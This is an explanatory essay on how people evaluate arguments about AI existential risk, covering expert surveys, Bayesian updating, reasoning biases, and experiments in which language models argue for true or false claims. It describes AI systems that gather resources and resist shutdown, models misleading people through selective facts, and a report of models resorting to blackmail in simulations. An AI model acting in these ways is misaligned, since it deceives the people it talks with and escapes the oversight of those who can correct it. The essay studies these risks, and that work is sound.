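# How people judge arguments about AI risk, and whether they act on them

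## What is being argued, and what does it mean to be persuaded?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he made this conditional on the machine remaining controllable, and much of the dispute is still about that condition. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the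 companies were gambling with humanity's future, and the argument reached people who had never followed it.

### The argument and its denials

Writers put the case in many ways, but most versions need four premises.

1. Companies or governments will build AI systems far more capable than people at the things that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
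3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and impossible to reach after a shutdown. Systems with very different goals will therefore tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.
4. People may fail to notice in time, or notice and be unable to stop it.

If all four hold, humanity could lose control of its future for good, or die out.

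Under instrumental convergence, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even if it neither fears death nor enjoys power. It will prove more theorems with ten data centres than with one, and none once someone has cut the power. The premise about unintended goals rests on the way engineers make current systems, which is to train a neural network until it behaves well rather than write its goals in line by line. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such networks as "grown" and hold that engineers cannot inspect what the networks are planning, according to a summary in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

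Each premise has some experts who reject it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compiled common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers and surveyed 111 AI experts on them. On capability, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defines as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods can produce it. On goals, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems and the rest disagreed or were neutral. Finally, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI.

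Other denials are more specific. One is that language models may grasp human aims better than an older kind of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. Another is that the first serious accidents may frighten governments into acting before anything worse happens.

Field's percentages are rough because about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed responded, and only around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The survey does show fairly well that certain opinions go together. Respondents who saw future AI as a tool also tended to think that an off switch would work and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, as opposed to the "uncontrollable agent" view. These opinions don't logically have to go together, since someone could think that dangerous AI is a century off and also that no off switch will stop it.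 Several of the answers may depend on one underlying picture of what AI is, or people may judge the conclusion first and the premises afterwards. A correlation in one small survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Valid, sound and persuasive

An argument is valid if nobody can consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, this argument is valid: every system smarter than its makers escapes their control; companies will build systems smarter than their makers; so those systems will escape their control. Whether it is sound depends on the first premise, a sweeping claim that nobody has been able to test.

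The version with four premises is more careful. Words like "some", "tend" and "may" make its premises easier to accept, but they also weaken its conclusion to a claim that something could happen. To estimate how probable that outcome is, a person has to assign a probability to each step, given that the earlier steps hold, and multiply them. Four steps at 80% each give about 41%.

A persuasive argument is one that raises its audience's credence in the conclusion, whether or not it is sound. Credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone's credence in an existential catastrophe caused by AI is informally called their "p(doom)". Unlike soundness, which depends on the argument and the world, persuasiveness depends on the argument and the audience, so a sound argument can fail to persuade.

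### How evidence moves a credence

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose a woman's p(doom) is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then learns something that she would have expected with 60% probability if catastrophe is coming and with 15% probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, and she multiplies:

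(1 : 19) × 4 = 4 : 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

A person's starting estimate matters a great deal. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If both groups saw the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the sceptics should move to about 0.4% and the concerned group to about 57%. Both would have updated correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points than before. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333.

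A likelihood ratio also applies only to a particular claim. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard. Of the 35 people whose estimate of the risk changed, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, and the paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This ratio compares the hypothesis that upward movement was as common as observed with the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move either way. It slightly overstates the support for the first hypothesis, which was fitted to the data. The ratio has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. To judge that, a listener would have to estimate how much more likely she was to meet an argument this good if its conclusion is true than if it is false, and there is no table of such values.

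Lohn, who writes for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, doubts that a single probability is the right thing to ask for. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But because you haven't seen the other three sides, the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Lohn argues that uncertainty about future AI comes far more from ignorance than from chance, and that a p(doom) of 25% could come from someone with a lot of evidence or almost none.

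This seems right as a warning about what people mean by their numbers, but it doesn't clearly make the numbers useless. Someone deciding what to do still needs to give the possibility some overall weight, and the less she knows, the more that weight will change when she learns something new.

### How far apart the credences are

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different panel,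 which includes AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). The institute surveyed them in May and June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's overall medians.

| Who answered | Outcome | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
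| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.4% |

The researchers probably did not change their minds much, even though their median doubled in about a year. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean on the same question went from 16.2% (among 1,321 respondents) to 18.3%. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reports that in the 2023 survey between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Portfolio puts that share at 51% in the later round,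 with the different wordings pooled. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied to the later survey, and AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies.

The means sit well above the medians because a minority gives very high answers: 26% of the December 2024 respondents said 25% or more.

The forecasting panel's figures can't be compared directly with the researchers', because the two questions count different outcomes. Killing a tenth of humanity falls well short of extinction, so a person should give it a higher probability than extinction by the same date. But the researchers' question also counts permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and the panel's does not. The panel is more useful for showing what changes its forecasts. The median expert gives the catastrophe a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030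 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. So a good part of p(doom) may be a view about how capable AI systems will get. Superforecasters disagree with the experts about how bad things will get, but they also think a much smaller disaster is likely. For one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 70% from superforecasters and 62% from experts.

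Even the word "catastrophic" means different things in different surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of p(doom).

Estimates from named individuals vary even more. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, at 99% and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at effectively zero. Among people who have worked at the leading companies, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says more than 10% within the next decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just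 make mathematicians obsolete?* reports all three with their conditions, which are easily lost. Hubinger was giving a personal view and rates the danger from today's models as low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the body of the article, but the summary at the top changes the next ten years to "this decade".

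Language models disagree much less than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10%. The paper does not treat the answers as independent judgements, which seems right given how much training text the models share.

### Following, finding compelling, believing, acting

Someone who says that the argument "convinced" her could mean at least four things.

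She may mean that she follows the argument, that is, she sees how the premises lead to the conclusion and which of them she could deny to avoid it. Many experts may not follow it in this sense. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, though a person can grasp the idea without knowing the term. Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the 63% figure. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety concepts, and concludes that the AI safety field should explain itself better. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find AI risk far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

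She may mean that she finds the argument compelling, in that it strikes her as strong and she has no reply ready. She can react this way without changing her credence in its conclusion, particularly if clever arguments have misled her before. She can consistently say that she finds no fault in the argument but doesn't believe its conclusion.

She may mean that her credence went up. Surveys of p(doom) try to measure this, and it is easy to confuse with agreeing to a statement. The sentence from the Center for AI Safety contains no probability, so a person at 1% and a person at 90% could both sign it. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about both. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the sentence and 43% put the risk below 40%, so more than a third of the room must have done both. The experts Field surveyed gave answers that contrast more sharply. 77% agreed that technical researchers should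 be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These answers can be consistent, because a person can think that the risk is 2%, that the public debate exaggerates it, and that 2% is enough to worry about.

Or she may mean that she now does something differently. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in 2026 with current and former staff of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, describes two people who took the danger seriously but made opposite choices. Neel Nanda puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work there reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development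 needs real government oversight. To predict whether Nanda would stay, one would need to know both his p(doom) and what he thinks his work achieves.

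## Why can a persuasive argument be wrong?

People often find an argument convincing and later learn that its conclusion is false. Being convinced is still evidence that a conclusion is true, but it is unreliable, and its weight depends on how often people find false claims just as convincing.

### What it is worth to find an argument convincing

Take a man with no special knowledge of AI whose p(doom) is 5%. He reads a book that argues for a much higher figure and finds it convincing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a competent writer who defends a true claim produces a case that convinces him 90% of the time, and that a competent writer who defends a false one manages it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5:

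(1 : 19) × 1.5 = 1.5 : 19, which is a probability of 1.5/20.5, or about 7.3%.

The book may have felt overwhelming, but it should raise his probability only from 5% to a little over 7%. Of a hundred alarming claims that each start at 5% probability, five are true. Writers would convince him of four or five of those, but also of 57 of the 95 false ones.

A success rate of 60% for false claims is plausible because the writer picks the examples, answers the objections that have good answers and can leave out the rest, and a newcomer doesn't know what is missing. The rate therefore depends on the reader as much as the writer. A specialist who catches most errors might find only 10% of the cases for false claims convincing. Her likelihood ratio would be 9, and the same book should raise her probability from 5% to about 32%.

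With these numbers, the man learns more from a book that fails to convince him than from one that succeeds. The book has a 10% chance of failing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so a failure should lower his credence to about 1.3%.

The likelihood ratio of 1.5 applies only to the fact that he found the book convincing. If the book reports an experiment and he can check the report, the experiment has its own likelihood ratio, which might be much higher or lower than 1.5. He has to rely on his feeling of conviction only for the parts he can't check, which for most readers are a large share of most books about AI.

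### When someone else chose the argument

Now suppose ten writers independently try to make the case, and an editor publishes only the best attempt. The chance that at least one of the ten would convince the man is practically 100% if the claim is true and 99.99% (1 − 0.4¹⁰) if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.0001, so his p(doom) should stay at 5%. Even if the book is the same one as before, he would almost certainly have ended up with a convincing book whether or not its claim was true.

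This is the problem of filtered evidence, meaning evidence or arguments that reach a person because someone selected them to support one side. It affects the specialist too. If she hears ten arguments for a false claim, the chance that at least one convinces her is about 65%. Her likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.5, and she ends up giving the claim a 7.5% probability, roughly the same as the layman did after reading a single unselected book.

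The attempts that the editor threw away were informative. If the man could read all ten and found nine convincing, he should go to about 34%. If he found six convincing, he should drop to about 0.2%, because four failures would be very surprising for a true claim. A reader who sees only the winner can't distinguish these situations. (He does learn a lot in one unlikely case. If even the best of ten attempts leaves him cold, the claim is in serious trouble.)

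The calculation assumes that the writers succeed or fail independently, but real writers borrow from one another. If all ten would have succeeded or failed together, selecting the best would leave the ratio at 1.5. So the ratio should lie between 1 and 1.5, and a reader rarely knows where in that range it falls.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. All ten writers may believe every word, and the editor may simply like good books. Podcast hosts also filter arguments when they invite the most articulate guest, as do friends when they forward an essay that impressed them. Writers have been reworking the argument for AI risk for decades, and the versions in circulation are mostly those that persuaded earlier audiences. The arguments against it have gone through the same process. Someone who reads only sceptics should therefore expect to find them convincing, so finding them convincing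 gives her little reason to lower her p(doom).

### Believable conclusions

Readers also filter arguments themselves, because they check them less carefully when they like the conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked 120 students in three experiments whether a conclusion followed from what they had read. The students were to assume that the information was true, so whether they believed the conclusion should not have affected their answers.

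One problem ran roughly as follows. No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. This is valid, although the conclusion sounds wrong. Another used the same premises to conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That sounds obviously right but doesn't follow, since the premises leave open that expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things there are. Pooled over the three experiments, the students accepted the conclusions at about these rates:

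| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call this effect belief bias. The students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in both columns, so logic did matter to them. But they accepted an invalid argument for something they believed more often than a valid argument for something they didn't. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage alone. The students still answered correctly in only 43% of cases where logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97% where the two agreed.

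The same rates give a rough measure of how strongly a person's acceptance of an argument indicates that it is valid. Students accepted valid arguments about 1.25 times as often as invalid ones when the conclusion was believable (89% against 71%), and 5.6 times as often when it was unbelievable (56% against 10%). If these figures carried over to arguments about AI, a reader who already expects catastrophe would learn almost nothing from finding another argument for it valid, while a reader who thinks the idea absurd would learn a good deal. The reverse would hold for arguments that AI is safe. The students were judging short logic puzzles, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

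Whether people believe a conclusion affects their judgment of an argument more when the argument is invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for this in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The first is that people start with the conclusion and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The second is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule it out. The explanations lead to different remedies, since telling people to check the logic addresses the first problem but not the second.

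In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question whether logic and belief are opposites. Theories that extend logic to degrees of probability don't need the contrast. Outside a laboratory, it is often sensible to judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 should look for a hidden division by zero, and shouldn't revise arithmetic if she can't find it. Similarly, someone who thinks human extinction is very improbable has some reason to doubt premises that lead to it. But she would be wrong to then treat her dislike of the argument as a further reason to think extinction improbable, because that counts her starting opinion twice.

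### Vivid scenarios

An argument about the future often comes as a story, and stories can lead people into a different error, the conjunction fallacy. They judge two things more probable together than one of them is alone, although the combination can never be more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then ranked eight statements about her by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. On average, doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory also ranked the combination higher.

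Tversky and Kahneman attribute the result to representativeness. People judge how well a description fits their picture of Linda and report that as a probability. Adding that she is a feminist improves the fit, but it can't make the description more probable. Ease of recall has a similar effect. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. A second group, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, gave a median of 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in the sixth position, but "-ing" words come to mind more easily.

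Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses a study that avoids a common objection to the Linda problem, that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations, and gave a higher figure. Each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

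But this study also has a more charitable reading. The forecasters who read about Poland had just learned of a plausible way for relations to break down. The other group may not have thought of it, and so may have set the probability of a suspension too low.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes almost month by month how an American company automates its own AI research. China steals one of the company's models, an arms race follows, and the story splits into two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people keep control. The chance that all this happens as written is tiny, since even a story with only ten independent details, each 70% likely, has about a 3% chance of being entirely right. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the argument for AI risk, ridiculed this kind of forecasting many years earlier.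 In *Burdensome Details*, he interrupts an imaginary futurist's story about an arms race to ask "how do you know it will be China?"

The defence is that the scenario in *AI 2027* only illustrates a much broader forecast, that AI systems may automate AI research within a few years and that people may then lose control of them. That forecast would be true if any of thousands of different stories happened. The scenario had to name some year and some rival country, because otherwise readers couldn't see whether the pieces fit together. When it was published, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later.

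This defence is logically sound. Showing that *AI 2027* almost certainly won't come true in detail doesn't show that its broader forecast is wrong, and critics who multiply the improbabilities of its plot are refuting a claim that *AI 2027* doesn't make. But the defence doesn't address how readers react. Someone who finishes the story with a higher p(doom) may have discovered a route to disaster that she had overlooked, which is a good reason to raise her estimate, or she may be responding to the amount of detail. The story's two endings offer a partial test. They can't both be more likely than not, so if each feels likely while she is reading it, the detail is probably responsible for much of her reaction.

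### Refusing to be convinced

If convincing arguments are such weak evidence, some people might do better to ignore them. Alexander made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and finding him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously right, as did the replies to them. He concluded that his sense of being convinced carried no information in this field (in the terms used above, its likelihood ratio was about 1), and that he should stick with the mainstream view however good the next book sounded.

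The title borrows from the psychology of animals that stop trying to escape after repeated failures, but Alexander thinks a similar refusal to be persuaded by arguments is often sensible. A person who can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and who acts on every argument she can't answer, will eventually lose her savings to a fraud or join a cult. On his account, someone who says "that sounds right, but I don't believe it" may understand her own limits better than the clever people who often mock her. Alexander himself still trusts his reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

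The obvious objection to a policy of ignoring all surprising arguments is that it would also throw out true warnings of something new. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. To a layperson that could easily have sounded like one more scare, and someone following the policy would have ignored it. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a person who gives every argument a likelihood ratio of 1 can't be warned of anything by an argument.

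A defender of the policy can reply that arguments aren't her only source of information. She can also wait for evidence that is harder to produce for a false claim, such as a measurement or a risky prediction that comes true. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, nobody needed to judge the quality of Molina and Rowland's reasoning. Waiting works less well for existential risk, because the decisive observation might come too late to help. How well it works there depends on whether smaller failures would come first.

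She can also defer to people who can judge the argument. For ozone, those people were atmospheric chemists. For AI risk, they are harder to identify, because AI researchers' estimates differ by large factors and few researchers have a record of correct forecasts about anything similar.

Another reply is that the policy was never meant for specialists, who have to keep taking strange arguments seriously, or nobody would investigate new dangers. Finally, someone can refuse to update without dismissing the danger. The man in the earlier example who ignores the book still has a p(doom) of 5% and can act on that.

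Given these replies, the policy is still fairly defensible for someone who can check very little, provided that she applies it evenly, which is difficult. If she says she can't judge arguments for AI risk but readily accepts a clever argument that AI is harmless, she is using the policy to justify keeping her opinion.

The policy would also be unnecessary if people could rely on ways of arguing that work better for true claims. Alexander calls these methods asymmetric weapons in another essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017). A controlled experiment or a careful debate, for example, should give more help to the side that is right. He calls methods that serve either side equally well, such as making a moving film or hiring a skilled publicist, symmetric weapons. A symmetric method has a likelihood ratio of 1 by definition, and a higher ratio means that the method favours the truth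 more. Researchers can test whether a method is asymmetric by having the same persuader use it to argue for true claims and for false ones.

### When language models argue for true and false claims

Language models suit this kind of test because a researcher can randomly assign a model to either side and have it hold thousands of conversations. In much early work, the models argued for only one side. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. Confidence fell by 10 points on a 100-point scale for the conspiracy theories and by 5 for the other beliefs. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or an expert made no detectable difference. The results suggest that the content of the messages caused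 the change, but they don't show whether equally fluent messages for the false side would have been as persuasive.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. Americans took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about general knowledge and events in the next two weeks. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. If the question was about a future event, the partner was assigned to argue with or against the recent trend. The best quiz-takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses.

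| Who the quiz-taker talked to | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against it. The gap between those two effects is small enough to be chance. The effects are even closer in size when measured in odds, since Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in the first case and roughly halved them in the second. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, 7.8 points in each direction.

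These results also give a measured likelihood ratio to replace the invented one. After talking to Claude, people accepted the answer it argued for 82.4% of the time when that answer was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.8. People working alone chose a given answer 70.2% of the time if it was right and 29.8% if it was wrong, a ratio of about 2.4. So a quiz-taker's opinion was weaker evidence of which answer was right after a conversation with a persuader who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong one. People who talked to Claude were also more confident, averaging 78.9% compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone, even though the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

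The ratio stayed well above 1 because many people already knew some of the answers. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a lay reader's ratio for an argument about AI risk could well be lower than 1.8.

Quiz questions also stir little emotion and are easy to settle. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for it or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. With its ordinary safeguards, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either case. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy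 theories as slightly stronger than those against, and said they had learned more new information from them.

These results contain one hint that the truth has an advantage. When the model without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% when it argued for one. Perhaps it takes a true argument to change a mind completely, even if a false one can make many people wonder. Costello and colleagues found this pattern after the fact and ask for further research before anyone relies on it.

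The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11.2 points, about as much as before, but arguments for them now raised it by only 4.8 points. The instruction therefore made the model noticeably more persuasive against the theories than for them, when it had been about equally persuasive in both directions. The model sometimes began by defending a theory and ended up arguing against it as the accurate facts accumulated.

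But 4.8 points is more than nothing. An automated fact-checker rated the claims in the two conditions as almost equally accurate, at 90 and 91 out of 100. The model had mostly stopped inventing things and instead misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. This is a form of filtered evidence. A reader who checked each claim about a conspiracy theory would usually have found it correct, but would still have been worse off for reading them. A carefully referenced article on either side of the AI debate could mislead readers in the same way.

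Both of these experiments used models from 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones as well, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments concerned British policy proposals, which can't be marked right or wrong, so they don't directly test whether the correct side is more persuasive, but they do show what kind of message persuades people. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about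 eight hours of paid preparation.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people were persuaded, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. With only 13 groups, that difference is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant. More directly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

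If this carries over to writing about AI, a list of forty reasons for alarm, or for calm, will tend to persuade readers more than a list of four, even when the extra thirty-six are poor. Readers could do little to protect themselves, so the accuracy of their beliefs would depend mainly on whether the persuader felt obliged to stick to the facts.

Most of the persuasive effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

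## Which arguments change people's minds, and by how much?

Most people who read or hear the case for AI risk don't change their estimate of the risk. Those who do tend to raise it, and people new to the subject seem to change their estimates the most. There is little strong evidence beyond that. Most of the experiments are small, several have no control group, and none has shown convincingly that one argument works better than another.

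### Single arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person gave a p(doom), read one short argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a p(doom) again. In the main round 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

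The average p(doom) in these polls was about 24%. Someone who goes from 24% to 25.3% is treating the argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, well below the 1.5 in the earlier example of the convincing book. Even this small rise may be partly due to chance. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

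One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text only described how AI might contribute to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. More reassuringly, it came third from last at raising p(doom), though two real arguments did worse.

The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI gives people tools that could cause a catastrophe or because change comes too fast. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents ranked lower. This ranking is tentative because about 45 people read each argument and about a third of them changed their answer, so each argument's place depends on about 16 people.

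The argument from expert opinion came last, which is surprising because people often cite worried experts in public. It probably came last because the text gave the experts' estimate as around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11% and so had good reason to lower their estimate. The same text might well raise the estimate of a reader who started at 1%, so the poll doesn't show that expert opinion is unpersuasive in general.

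In the first round, AI Impacts also listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. The rounds ran one after another with different people, so something else may have changed too. But the reversal is what one would expect if readers don't allow for having seen only one side's arguments.

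Field tried longer passages on a more expert audience. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about technology by Bill Joy that concentrates on technologies other than AI
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid scenario of the near future
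- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as a control because it avoided artificial general intelligence and existential risk.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but neither the rise nor the differences between readings were statistically significant. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. That fits Vael Gates's earlier interviews about risk with AI researchers, who preferred technical material by other researchers to philosophical material. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that nobody can extrapolate a trend from a set of data points.

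Field suggests that the experts reacted similarly to such different texts because they hold robust worldviews and find it hard to change their minds. His sample was too small to support much of this. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading. If they were spread evenly, about 22 people saw each text, and a comparison between two groups of that size will miss a true difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time. Few short texts have an effect that large, so the data can't show whether the experts were immovable or changed their minds about as much as AI Impacts' participants did.

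### A packet, a talk and an interview

Longer treatments seem to have larger effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans without a computer science background seven or eight pages to read. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, so 718 participants read one of two versions of a neutral explanation of language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version used the phrase "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other used "the mechanisms behind them".

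The remaining 97 read a packet of warnings with excerpts from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

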